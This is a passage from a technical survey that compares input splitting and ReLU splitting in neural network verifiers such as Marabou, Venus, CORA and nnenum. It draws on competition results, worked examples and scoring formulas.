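| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |
| Total | | 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 |

Input splitting did slightly better than ReLU splitting on ACAS Xu and much worse on the two image sets. With eight cores, it solved fewer image problems than one core did without splitting. According to the paper, splitting one of many inputs fixes hardly any ReLUs. Each piece may then be almost as hard as the original problem, so Marabou spends its time on attempts that reach the time limit.

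In these results, a hybrid strategy that splits inputs on ACAS Xu and ReLUs on the image sets solves 559 problems, 143 more than splitting inputs everywhere but only 5 more than splitting ReLUs everywhere. For this version of Marabou, always splitting ReLUs would have been almost as good as choosing by size. Input splitting may help more in a tool that creates millions of boxes and does no ReLU splitting inside them.

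The researchers assigned a split type to each family of networks and calculated the hybrid's total from the runs they already had. They did not build a separate program that chose the split type by problem size.

#### The default today

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) makes this an automatic rule. In Split-and-Conquer mode, Marabou splits the input if it has ten or fewer dimensions, and otherwise splits on a ReLU or another piecewise-linear function. This is only the default, and Marabou includes both strategies. Since the 2020 tests, Marabou has replaced the Reluplex procedure that solved each piece with a newer one called DeepSoI, so the old results may not carry over exactly.

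*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same reasoning to networks whose neurons output only −1 or 1. It calls Marabou's input division effective for networks with "only a few input neurons" but gives no number. Its alternative is to split on the sign of a neuron's incoming value, again preferring neurons in early layers and with polarity near 0.

Marabou's 2021 competition entry ran a MILP solver on some processors and a new search procedure on the rest, according to Bak and colleagues. For the 2024 entry, which finished third, Marabou's developers described a "uniform solving strategy" with Split-and-Conquer for parallel work, as Brix, Bak and colleagues report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). If that entry kept the default threshold, it would have split inputs on ACAS Xu, cGAN, LinearizeNN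 and TLL Verify Bench, and ReLUs on image benchmarks such as CIFAR100.

### Why ten?

Wu and colleagues give no reason for choosing ten. The 2020 paper also uses ten as a threshold, but for other settings. With ten inputs or fewer, Marabou turned on an extra method for tightening bounds and split a ReLU after one attempt to repair it instead of 20. The researchers chose their parameters with a grid search on a small subset of the benchmarks, trying many combinations of settings. The threshold for the split type may have come from there.

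The 2020 comparison could not have shown that ten was the best threshold, because it included networks with 5 inputs and networks with 128 or more, but none in between. Any threshold from 5 to 127 would have produced the same hybrid.

In principle, a threshold could be calculated from the number of boxes a verifier can process. A million boxes is enough to halve each of 20 inputs once or each of 10 inputs twice, so a threshold of about ten inputs would suit a tool that can process a million boxes on problems that need two rounds of halving. A thousand boxes would allow only one round with ten inputs. The best threshold depends on the hardware, the time limit and how small the boxes have to be, so there is no particular reason to expect a number chosen for Marabou on eight processor cores to suit a verifier that runs on a GPU. None of the four tools' descriptions includes a calculation like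 this.

For most VNN-COMP benchmarks, the exact input-size threshold would make no difference. Ladner and colleagues list input dimensions for 25 of the benchmarks from 2026. Seven of these never exceed 6 inputs and 14 always have at least 22, so any threshold from 6 to 21 would sort those 21 benchmarks the same way. Three others, NN4Sys, SAT ReLU and ReluSplitter, contain both small and large problems, and the entry for Yolo appears to be a mistake.

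Which inputs the verifier counts can matter more. The robustness properties in Collins RUL vary only a few of the inputs. With a threshold of ten, a verifier that counted every input would choose ReLU splitting for the whole benchmark, while one that counted only the inputs that vary would choose input splitting for some properties. Marabou removes constant variables before it starts solving, but Wu and colleagues don't specify whether it counts the inputs before or after that step.

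## Which verifiers use both kinds of split in one run?

Venus and CORA, two tools that have entered VNN-COMP, can use both kinds of split on the same property, whereas a size rule fixes the kind before the search begins. Venus splits the input as long as this makes enough ReLUs stable, then passes each piece to a MILP solver that branches on ReLUs. CORA scores inputs and ReLUs together at every step and splits the one with the highest score. Two newer methods from outside the competition make the two kinds harder to tell apart. One splits the input box along the boundary where a ReLU switches on, and the other can also split intermediate values in the computation.

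### Venus: inputs first, then ReLUs

Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, present the first version of Venus, a verifier from Imperial College London. SAIL, the group that developed it, entered it in the first VNN-COMP the same year. Venus decides how far to divide a problem by its stability ratio, the share of ReLUs that are stable within a given box:

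1. Halve the range of each input in turn, and recompute the neuron ranges in both halves.
2. Average the stability ratios of the two halves, and pick the input with the highest average.
3. Test whether this cut is worthwhile. If it is, keep both halves and start again on each.
4. If it is not, drop the cut and pass the undivided piece to the MILP solver, which branches on the remaining unstable ReLUs.

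The test in step 3 compares scores. Let R be the stability ratio of the original problem, r that of the current piece and d the depth of the piece, where the original problem has depth 1 and each cut adds 1. Then

score = (r − R) / d^(1/m),

where m is a setting. Venus makes the cut only if the two halves, at depth d + 1, have a higher average score than the piece has now. There is also a cut-off: once r exceeds it, Venus stops cutting whatever the scores.

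The original problem scores 0, so the first cut passes if it raises the average number of stable ReLUs at all. After that, the gain r − R has to grow by a factor of more than ((d + 1)/d)^(1/m). Suppose 120 of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network are stable at first, and 150 are stable in one of the first two halves. The next cut then has to raise the average number of stable ReLUs by about 0.6 if m = 20, or 3.2 if m = 4.

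The required growth falls with depth, although Botoeva and colleagues describe the divisor as a penalty on deep splitting. With m = 4, the required growth is 10.7% at depth 2 and 2.4% at depth 10. This may be why Venus also needs the cut-off.

The paper gives two groups of settings and no common default. For ACAS Xu, the researchers set m to 20 and the cut-off to 0.7, so Venus stopped cutting a piece once fewer than 90 of its 300 ReLUs were unstable. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they set m to 4 and the cut-off to 0.4. They recommend a high m for networks with few inputs and a low m for networks with many, so the user accounts for the number of inputs, which isn't in the formula, when choosing m.

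In clear cases, the stability ratio would lead to the right choice without this help. In example B, with 100 inputs and one ReLU, no single cut makes the ReLU stable, so every trial cut scores 0 and Venus passes the whole problem to the MILP solver, which needs to branch only once. But the test measures only the effect of the next cut. In the report's first example, where the ReLU receives x₁ − x₂, the first cut doesn't make the ReLU stable, although a second would make it stable in two of the four boxes. Venus would stop before the first cut. That does no harm with one ReLU, but in a larger network the same limitation could end the cutting too early.

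### How one ReLU can fix another

After the cutting stops, Venus helps the MILP solver by looking for dependencies. Two unstable ReLUs have a dependency if fixing the state of one forces the state of the other. Botoeva and colleagues give an example in which two first-layer ReLUs have outputs p, between 0 and 2, and q, between 0 and 1. A ReLU in the next layer receives p − q, which lies in [−1, 2], so it is unstable. If the ReLU that produces q is off, then q = 0 and the next-layer ReLU receives p. Since p is never negative, the next-layer ReLU must be on.

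Let δ₁ be the MILP variable for the ReLU that produces q and δ₂ the one for the ReLU in the next layer, where 1 means on and 0 means off. Venus can then add the constraint

δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1.

This excludes one of the four on-off combinations for the pair, and therefore a quarter of all the on-off patterns in the network. NeuralSAT's learned clauses express the same kind of fact, but NeuralSAT finds them after a branch fails, whereas Venus derives such facts from the neuron ranges.

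Venus searches for dependencies while the solver is running, because each ReLU the solver fixes can narrow other ranges and create new dependencies. Some of these may hold only under the solver's current assumptions. For example, if the solver had assumed that a third ReLU was off, Venus would add δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ ≥ 1, which has no effect when the third ReLU is on. The search takes time, so Venus runs it at only a small fraction of the points where the solver lets outside code intervene. On MNIST, searching at about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 of these points worked best.

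Input splits can help the solver by leaving fewer unstable ReLUs and by narrowing the ranges, which creates more dependencies among the unstable ReLUs that remain. Botoeva and colleagues turned the dependency search off on ACAS Xu, so those results come from input splits and MILP alone.

### Does the combination help?

Venus solved 170 of 172 ACAS Xu properties with a limit of one hour each. NSVerify, a plain MILP verifier that does not split the input, solved 6. Botoeva and colleagues take this as evidence for input splitting, but input splitting probably explains only part of the gap, because Venus also computes tighter neuron ranges and adds constraints that strengthen the MILP problem. NSVerify also hit a 24-hour limit on the whole set. Twenty-four one-hour timeouts would reach that limit, so it may never have started most of the properties.

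A test on 100 MNIST properties distinguishes the effects of the components more clearly. The average times below cover the 97 properties that every version solved. "Ideal" constraints are the ones that strengthen the MILP problem.

| Version of Venus | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MILP | 38.2 s | 98 |
| Input cuts | 42.6 s | 98 |
| Ideal constraints | 36.0 s | 100 |
| Ideal constraints and input cuts | 36.8 s | 100 |
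| Dependencies | 25.8 s | 98 |
| Everything | 26.5 s | 100 |

Input splitting made Venus slightly slower in both direct comparisons, as the usual advice predicts for networks with 784 inputs. The stopping test is supposed to prevent unhelpful splits, but evaluating candidate splits also takes time. Before each decision, Venus recomputes the neuron ranges for two halves per input, which means 1,568 boxes on MNIST but only 10 on ACAS Xu. The comparisons did not include ACAS Xu, where input splitting should help most.

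### Venus2 and Bright

The second version, Venus2, entered VNN-COMP 2021 and finished seventh. According to its developers in the report by Bak and colleagues, it still adds dependency constraints to the MILP problem, but also uses dependencies to divide the problem beforehand. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) explains this method. The verifier builds a graph of all the dependencies and splits the ReLU that the most others depend on. In each piece, it fixes the state of that ReLU and of every ReLU whose state follows from it. It repeats this to a preset depth, then gives the pieces to MILP solvers that can run in parallel.

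In the example above, splitting the ReLU that produces q would fix two ReLUs in one of the pieces. The 2020 version left the choice of ReLU entirely to the MILP solver. The 2021 paper reports a 145% performance gain over the best complete verifiers on the fully connected ReLU networks from the first VNN-COMP.

This method splits only ReLUs and uses a fixed depth instead of the stability test. The competition description doesn't mention input splits, so Venus2 may have dropped them or kept the old procedure for ACAS Xu. Either way, the 2021 entry's results are not evidence about the 2020 design.

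Botoeva is now one of the two developers of Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent that finished seventh in 2026. According to a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, Bright runs branch and bound on a GPU and can pass subproblems to a MILP solver "under certain conditions". The description does not include those conditions or whether Bright splits inputs or ReLUs before the handover.

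### CORA: one ranking for inputs and ReLUs

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, finished fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. Its developers describe "simultaneous input and neuron splitting" in the reports by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) explains how CORA chooses. In the version it describes, each step splits either one input at the middle of its range or one unstable ReLU at zero. "Simultaneous" therefore seems to mean that CORA chooses between the two types at each step, although the competition entries may make more than one split at a time.

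Like PyRAT, CORA uses zonotopes, with one symbol for each input and each approximated ReLU. It measures the size of the output set by F, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the symbols' weights in the outputs. If rᵢ is half the width of input i's range and eⱼ is half the width of ReLU j's approximation error, the scores are

score(input i) = rᵢ · ∂F/∂rᵢ and score(ReLU j) = eⱼ · ∂F/∂eⱼ.

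Each score estimates how much F would fall if the input's range or the ReLU's error shrank to zero. This puts both types of split on one scale, but to a first approximation the rule overrates input splits by a factor of two, because a ReLU split can remove the ReLU's whole error while an input split removes only half of the input's range. The formula from Henriksen and Lomuscio includes a factor of ½ to correct for this.

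The score also measures the size of the output set when what matters is the error in it. In the three-input example from the section on branching scores, the zonotope for the output is

y = 1 + 3x₃ + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the error symbols of the two ReLUs. F is about 3.1. The input x₃ scores 2.9 and every other candidate scores less than 0.1, so CORA would cut x₃ first, the same mistake that the simple BaBSB score makes.

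#### From a ReLU split to a smaller box

In a zonotope, a ReLU's incoming value is a weighted sum of symbols, so assuming the value is non-negative puts a linear constraint on the symbols. CORA computes the range that this constraint leaves for each input. To save memory, it stores the resulting box with the new subproblem instead of the constraint.

This step loses some of the information in the split. Suppose x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and a ReLU receives x₁ + x₂ − 1. In the piece where the ReLU is on, both inputs must be at least 0, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its area, but the ReLU's incoming value still ranges from −1 to 1 over that smaller box. In the piece where the ReLU is off, the box doesn't shrink at all. Koller and colleagues do not mention CORA also recording the ReLU's state. If it doesn't, a ReLU split is only a way of choosing how to shrink the input box, and the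 argument that ReLU splitting is complete because no approximation remains at the end does not apply.

CORA shrinks the box further by discarding inputs that it has already proved safe. Take

f = ReLU(x) − x/4 + 0.1,

with x in [−1, 1], where the property is f > 0. The zonotope for the ReLU is x/2 + ¼ + ¼ε, which gives f = x/4 + 0.35 + ¼ε. Its minimum is −0.15, so the first pass fails. But f can be zero or less only if x/4 + 0.1 ≤ 0, taking the most favourable error, ε = −1. Any counterexample must therefore have x ≤ −0.4. On the box [−1, −0.4] the ReLU is off and f is at least 0.2, which completes the proof without a split.

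For several inputs, CORA uses the same calculation as relaxed clipping in α,β-CROWN. It runs a fixed 8 rounds of refinement on each new piece, with up to 4 passes over the ranges in each round.

The quick calculation adds very few subproblems. On the 45 ACAS Xu instances of property 1, computing the exact smallest box took an average of 823 seconds and 277.0 subproblems per instance, while the quick version took 1.0 second and 277.6 subproblems.

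#### What the tests of CORA show

Koller and colleagues ran CORA with and without refinement on eight benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024, one of which is also called CORA. Each cell shows the figure without refinement first, then the figure with it. The averages cover only instances that both versions solved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Average subproblems | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 117.6 / 110.8 | 18.7 / 36.1 s | 32 / 32 |
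| LinearizeNN | 4 | 38.0 / 31.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 s | 60 / 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 1,611 / 652 | 0.7 / 0.8 s | 185 / 185 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,402 / 1,529 | 1.6 / 0.3 s | 873 / 963 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400 to 800 | 3.5 / 1.5 | 8.6 / 0.1 s | 62 / 62 |
| Dist Shift | 792 | 64.8 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 s | 71 / 71 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 3.5 / 1 | 4.9 / 0.1 s | 72 / 146 |
| Metaroom | 5,376 | 18.8 / 18.5 | 7.6 / 1.1 s | 93 / 97 |

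Refinement always reduced the number of subproblems, but it raised the average time on the three benchmarks with 5 inputs or fewer. On ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN, plain splitting was already fast. On TLL Verify Bench, refinement removed only about 6% of the subproblems, too few to make up for the time the extra rounds took. Refinement did help with the hardest ACAS Xu instances, reducing the longest time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

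Refinement solved 168 more instances in total, finding counterexamples for 155 and proofs for only 13, all on safeNLP. A smaller box around the possible counterexamples makes them easier to find.

A second test compared the score based on F with one based on the network's ordinary gradient at the centre of the box, both with refinement on. Both scores rank inputs and ReLUs together, so the test shows the effect of the ranking method. On ACAS Xu, the F score cut the average number of subproblems from 8,581 to 620 and solved 185 instances instead of 183. On safeNLP, it cut the average from 6,334 to 1,478.

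Neither test shows whether mixing the types helps. Testing that would require one run restricted to input splits and another restricted to ReLU splits, and Koller and colleagues report neither. They also don't report how often CORA picks each type. The image benchmarks would reveal little about mixing because the solved instances needed so few subproblems. ACAS Xu and safeNLP would be better benchmarks for this comparison because their searches are longer.

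### Cutting inputs along a ReLU's boundary

Ordinary input splitting cuts the input box along one axis at a time. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) presents DCut, a verifier that can cut in other directions. DCut picks an unstable ReLU and cuts the box along a plane given by the linear bounds on that ReLU's incoming value. In example B, it could make the single cut at s = 0, which axis-by-axis splitting cannot do.

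Hjort and Rezine illustrate the method with a small network that computes the larger of two inputs,

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x),

with both inputs in [0, 1]. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Without splitting, the upper bound is 1.5. Suppose a verifier keeps halving the range of x and looks at the piece nearest x = 1. After n cuts, the bound there is

1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1),

which gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it. A cut along y = x settles the matter at once, because the output is y on one side and x on the other. The example is a hard one for ordinary cuts because the property has no margin. If the task were to prove that the output stays below 1.01, seven cuts of x would be enough for that piece.

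Bound propagation needs a box, but cutting a square along its diagonal leaves two triangles. DCut therefore rotates the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses linear programming to find the range of each new coordinate. These linear programs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they stay small even if the network is large. In the example, the rotated box also includes points outside the original square, and the bound is still 1.5. But DCut has now established that the ReLU is on, so it repeats the calculation in the original coordinates with the ReLU fixed on and gets the exact bound of 1.

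In deeper layers, a neuron's incoming value is no longer a linear function of the inputs, and its lower and upper linear bounds differ. The cut can then produce three pieces. In one, the lower bound is non-negative and the ReLU is certainly on. In another, the upper bound is at most zero and the ReLU is certainly off. In the strip between them, the ReLU may be either on or off. Because of that strip, DCut is not guaranteed to finish in general.

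On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which cuts along the axes, in 93.5% of instances. For one instance of property 3, it proved 64 subproblems, compared with ReluVal's 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of instances, since solving linear programs takes time. It also uses the linear bounds from Neurify, ReluVal's successor, so some of the reduction may come from better bounding. A comparison with β-CROWN would be more informative, because β-CROWN also uses a ReLU's boundary but needs neither rotated boxes nor linear programming.

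### CLIPPER: splitting between the input and the output

CLIPPER, the verifier for control systems in *Closing the Loop*, can split on the starting state, the controller's neurons, or the state at any later step. It can split on later states because it represents the system's behaviour over time as one computation, in which each step contains a copy of the controller network and the equations of motion.

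Splitting a later state resembles a ReLU split because it restricts a value inside the computation. It also resembles an input split because it narrows the input range of the next copy of the controller and improves the approximations of the equations of motion. At each step, CLIPPER makes the split with the largest estimated gain, using the gradient rule from the section on branching scores.

CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances from a 2025 competition for control systems, and CORA was next with 8. CLIPPER proved the property for 6 of its 10. For the other 4, where the property is false, it computed the set of states the system can reach. A separate test gave CLIPPER 96 pieces and compared cuts at any step with cuts to the starting state alone. Allowing later cuts made the final set of reachable states 1.4 times smaller on one problem and 1.7 times smaller on another, but took 15% to 25% longer.

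### Measurement, estimate or schedule?

Of these designs, only the 2020 version of Venus uses a measured result to decide when to switch from input splits to ReLU splits. It makes each trial input split, recomputes the neuron ranges and counts the stable ReLUs. Venus switches when input splits no longer make enough ReLUs stable, without checking whether a ReLU split would do better, and it never returns to input splits. A person also sets the cut-off and m separately for each family of networks.

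CORA and CLIPPER consider both input and ReLU splits and can alternate between them, but they rely on gradients to estimate a split's effect without carrying it out. DCut does not switch between them because all its cuts are input cuts that follow a ReLU.

The other triggers are preset limits on depth or time. Venus2's branching method switches to MILP at a preset depth, regardless of how many ReLUs are still unstable. Marabou's Split-and-Conquer mode also uses both types of split when it divides a problem by input, because its solver splits ReLUs inside each piece. If the solver reaches the time limit on a piece, Marabou splits that piece's inputs again. A timeout shows that a piece is hard, but not which type of split would make it easier.

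## Do few inputs always favour input splitting?

Few inputs do not always favour input splitting. nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that splits ReLUs, had the highest score on ACAS Xu in VNN-COMP 2021, and in 2026 it still proved every true property in that benchmark. ACAS Xu has only 5 inputs, so the usual advice would be to use a tool that splits inputs. However, nnenum does badly on TLL Verify Bench, which has 2 inputs.

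### How nnenum splits ReLUs

nnenum carries a set of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. It stores them as a star set,

{c + Vα : Aα ≤ b}.

Here α is a list of variables, c + Vα gives the values in the current layer, and Aα ≤ b is a list of linear constraints on the variables. At the start, the variables are the network's inputs and the constraints describe the input box. The weighted sums in each layer change c and V, but not the variables or the constraints.

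At each ReLU, nnenum finds the lowest and highest incoming value z in the set. If the range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is stable and nnenum leaves the set whole. If it does, nnenum splits the ReLU by making two copies of the set and adding the constraint z ≥ 0 to one and z ≤ 0 to the other. If nnenum treats every ReLU this way, the output in each final piece is a linear function of the inputs. Linear programming then shows whether the piece violates the property, and if so, the solution is a real counterexample.

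Splitting at every crossing can create far too many pieces, so nnenum tries over-approximations first. Bak and colleagues list three types of fast zonotopes, as well as tighter star sets that enclose each unstable ReLU in a triangle. The triangle is bounded by the usual upper line and both lower lines, 0 and z. If an over-approximation proves the property for a piece, that piece needs no more splits. Otherwise, nnenum splits a ReLU exactly and tries again on both halves.

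In example A, where y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁, the linear program finds the true minimum of 0 without a split because the triangle keeps both lower lines for each ReLU, whereas CROWN can use only one.

The triangles fail on the variant of example B, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), where the lower bound is −0.5. Then nnenum splits the first ReLU at s = 0. In the half with s ≥ 0, a linear program shows that the second ReLU is also always on, so the output is 0. In the other half, both ReLUs are off and the output is again 0. The proof takes two pieces instead of the four that ReLU splitting needed earlier, because two of the four on-off combinations can't occur.

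None of the descriptions of nnenum in the 2021, 2025 and 2026 competition reports mentions cutting the range of an input.

### Why few inputs help nnenum too

With few inputs, nnenum's linear programs stay small. If all splits so far are exact, the star set has one variable per input: 5 for ACAS Xu and 784 for an MNIST classifier. Each further split adds a constraint but no variable. Only triangle relaxations add variables, one for each ReLU they approximate.

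Few inputs also limit how many on-off combinations can occur. Each first-layer ReLU switches on along a flat boundary in the input space. With n inputs, m such boundaries divide the space into at most

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m boundaries. ACAS Xu has 50 ReLUs per layer and 5 inputs, so the first layer has at most about 2.4 million possible combinations, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, if every combination could occur. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ can occur.

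The same limit applies to each later layer within each region. Across all six layers, it allows at most about 10³⁸ combinations, compared with 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) in the simple count. This is still far too many to enumerate, so nnenum also depends on its over-approximations. RPM, a 2021 entrant that computes exact sets and has no parallel version, solved only 72 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, while nnenum solved 185.

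Having fewer inputs reduces both the number of boxes and the number of possible combinations of ReLU states. The usual argument, which compares 2ⁿ boxes with 2^N combinations, accounts only for the first reduction. With a single input, the two kinds of split are almost the same, because splitting a first-layer ReLU divides the input's range at the point where the neuron switches on.

nnenum's other results from 2021 fit this explanation. On mnistfc, a set of MNIST classifiers with 784 inputs, it solved 47 of 90 instances, compared with 70 for α,β-CROWN. On oval21, which has 3,072 inputs, it solved 3 of 30, compared with 14. The networks were also larger than those in ACAS Xu, so the number of inputs is only part of the reason.

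### The ACAS Xu result from 2021

The clearest case against the usual advice is one ACAS Xu instance, property 2 on network 4-2. These are the five tools that proved it within the 116-second limit:

| Tool | Time | Hardware | Split type |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 6.4 s | CPU | ReLU |
| Venus2 | 10.5 s | CPU | ReLU, possibly inputs too |
| VeriNet | 41.1 s | CPU | ReLU |
| OVAL | 62.5 s | GPU | probably input |
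| α,β-CROWN | 64.8 s | GPU | not stated for 2021 |

Six other tools timed out, although one of them, DNNF, only searches for counterexamples and could not have proved the property.

VeriNet, from Imperial College London, includes the DEEPSPLIT scoring method, which can score inputs as well as ReLUs. VeriNet's competition description mentions only node splitting, though. α,β-CROWN's description for that year covers β-CROWN, which handles ReLU splits, but doesn't specify what the tool did on ACAS Xu. So the table doesn't establish that two ReLU splitters beat two input splitters. The three fastest tools also ran on CPUs and the other two on GPUs, so hardware separates them just as well as split type does.

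Bak and colleagues include this result only to show how to read the log files, so it may not be typical. That year, nnenum's developer had also adjusted the tool's linear-programming time limits for ACAS Xu.

Across the whole benchmark, nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of 186 instances. nnenum came first because of the speed bonus. It was fastest or tied for fastest on 155 instances, compared with 117 for VeriNet, 98 for OVAL and 67 for α,β-CROWN.

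By 2026, the order on the same instance had reversed, with α,β-CROWN taking 3.9 seconds and nnenum 67.9. These runtimes come from the report by Ladner and colleagues, which lists the instance as number 73, as the 2021 logs do. Since 2021, α,β-CROWN had added clipping, which greatly reduced the number of subproblems on an instance with this number. The report doesn't explain why nnenum took ten times as long as in 2021, but its split type had not changed. Differences between versions and machines can therefore be as large as the gap that seemed to favour ReLU splitting.

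### Results from 2025 and 2026

The next table shows how many instances each tool solved in 2025 and 2026, including both proofs and counterexamples. A dash means the tool doesn't appear in that year's results for the benchmark. The 2025 figures for ACAS Xu come from the scoring by Kaulen and colleagues that allows counterexamples a rounding error of one millionth.

| Benchmark (instances) | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | nnenum |
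|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split type | | input on ACAS Xu | input if small | input if few | both | ReLU |
| TLL Verify Bench (32) | 2 | 32 / 32 | 32 / 32 | 32 / 32 | 32 / 31 | 18 / 14 |
| cersyve (12) | 2 to 6 | 12 / 12 | 8 / 11 | 10 / 12 | 11 / 11 | – / 3 |
| LinearizeNN (60) | 4 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| ACAS Xu (186) | 5 | 186 / 186 | 185 / 186 | 186 / 183 | 183 / 184 | 186 / 183 |
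| cGAN (21) | 5 | 21 / 20 | 21 / 19 | 21 / 16 | – / 7 | 17 / 1 |
| LSNC-ReLU (80) | 6 | 80 / 80 | – / 8 | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| safeNLP (1,080) | 30 | 1,080 / 1,080 | 978 / 1,047 | 1,070 / 963 | 982 / 897 | 976 / 841 |
| sat_relu (100) | 2 to 100 | 100 / 100 | 59 / 89 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 44 / 31 |

Vibecheck, whose split type is unknown, entered only in 2026. It solved 20 of the 21 cGAN instances and every instance in the other seven benchmarks.

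Results on ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN no longer show a difference between the two split types, because tools of both kinds solve almost every instance. The three ACAS Xu instances that nnenum missed in 2026 required finding a counterexample rather than proving the property.

TLL Verify Bench fits the usual advice well. The four tools that can split inputs solved at least 31 of the 32 instances, while nnenum solved 18 and 14. The benchmark's networks combine up to 64 linear functions by taking minima and maxima. Sixty-four functions form 2,016 pairs, and the lines where paired functions are equal could divide the input square into as many as 2 million regions. nnenum may have to separate many of these regions and pass each one through a network with up to 67 million parameters. Input splitting can discard a box as soon as the output is clearly on the right side of the threshold, even if the box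 contains many of these lines.

LSNC-ReLU shows that input splitting isn't enough by itself. The network has 6 inputs and only 275 parameters, but PyRAT proved none of its properties in 2026, and the 8 instances it solved were all counterexamples. NeuralSAT doesn't appear in the results, possibly because it timed out on every instance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties. α,β-CROWN's clipping, which suits stability properties like these, may account for much of its advantage.

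The sat_relu benchmark translates logical formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables into networks with one input per variable. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, but extra ReLUs reject all values except 0 and 1. nnenum proved only 3 of the 50 true properties in 2026. NeuralSAT proved all 50, and under its rule it would use neuron splitting for the larger formulas, so nnenum's result is hardly evidence for input splitting.

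### Agate and a tool that never splits

Agate, submitted as an early version, is the only 2026 entrant whose description mentions input splitting but no other kind of splitting. One part of Agate searches for counterexamples while another splits inputs and bounds the output by interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a range and ignores that neurons depend on the same inputs. For ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), it subtracts one range of [0, 1] from another and gets a lower bound of −1, which is looser than the −0.5 from linear bounds.

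Agate finished last with a score of 0, but this doesn't reflect how well its splitting worked. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, and the organisers penalised it for 955 incorrect or missing ones.

Agate's proofs are still informative, especially beside those of SuperSimple, a baseline tool by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University. SuperSimple runs CROWN, α-CROWN and a counterexample search, and never splits. The table shows how many properties each tool proved in 2026. The "best" column leaves out SobolBox, which estimates the output range from samples and so can't really prove anything.

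| Benchmark | Best tool | SuperSimple (no splits) | Agate (input splits) | nnenum (ReLU splits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 20 | – | 6 | 3 |
| cersyve | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 59 | 14 | 0 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 54 | 85 | 139 |
| cGAN | 8 | – | 0 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 68 | – | 0 | – |
| safeNLP | 418 | 161 | 162 | 262 |
| sat_relu | 50 | 31 | 1 | 3 |

SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties on ACAS Xu, so for a tool with the same bounds, the split type could matter on at most the other 85. On safeNLP, it proved 161 of 418. Its 31 proofs on sat_relu are less trustworthy, because the organisers penalised 14 of its other answers there.

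Agate proved more than SuperSimple on ACAS Xu, so making many input cuts can make up for very loose bounds when there are 5 inputs. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, the two were almost level. On LinearizeNN, which has only 4 inputs, Agate proved nothing and nnenum proved everything. Agate may have proved nothing on some benchmarks for other reasons, because it didn't yet support every network operation or strict inequalities in properties.

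### Wide and narrow input ranges

The runtimes from 2026 suggest that the width of the input ranges matters as well as the number of inputs. ACAS Xu's properties 1, 3 and 4 all have 5 inputs. Property 1 concerns a distant, slow aircraft and allows any value for both angles that describe its direction. Properties 3 and 4 concern an aircraft almost directly ahead, so one of the angles can vary only a little.

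Agate proved only 3 of the 45 instances of property 1, but nearly all the true instances of properties 3 and 4. With interval bounds, wide input ranges need many more splits.

A comparison of nnenum with PyRAT, which presumably splits inputs on networks this small, shows that wide ranges can slow ReLU splitting too:

| Instances | nnenum, typical time | nnenum, longest | PyRAT, typical time | PyRAT, longest |
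|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | about 5 s | 77.5 s | about 1.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Properties 3 and 4, true instances | about 0.2 s | 2.4 s | about 1.1 s | 3.3 s |

nnenum was slower on almost every instance of property 1 and faster on almost every true instance of the other two. A constant difference in hardware speed can't explain this reversal, because both tools used the same machines throughout. A narrow box leaves few ReLUs unstable, so nnenum has little to split. A wide box can leave many unstable, and the number of pieces can then grow quickly.

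This comparison doesn't isolate the split type, because the tools also use different bounds. The times for properties 3 and 4 are also so short that errors in subtracting each tool's start-up time could affect the comparison. But the results suggest that a rule based only on the number of inputs is incomplete, because that number is the same in both rows.

### Why the competition tables can't settle the question

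Entrants differ in their bounding methods, counterexample searches, hardware and code, and these can affect the results as much as the split type does. The clearest sign of this is that results differ widely between tools that split in the same way.

- NNV, from Vanderbilt University, also uses star sets and ends with an exact analysis when it can. It proved 71 ACAS Xu properties in 2025 and 130 in 2026. nnenum proved 139 in both years.
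- Debona is a modified copy of an earlier version of VeriNet, with a different way of computing bounds. In 2021, it solved 126 ACAS Xu instances, compared with VeriNet's 185.
- PyRAT moved from a machine without a GPU in 2025 to one with a GPU in 2026. It solved 30 more sat_relu instances and 69 more on safeNLP, although the description of its splitting rule stayed the same.

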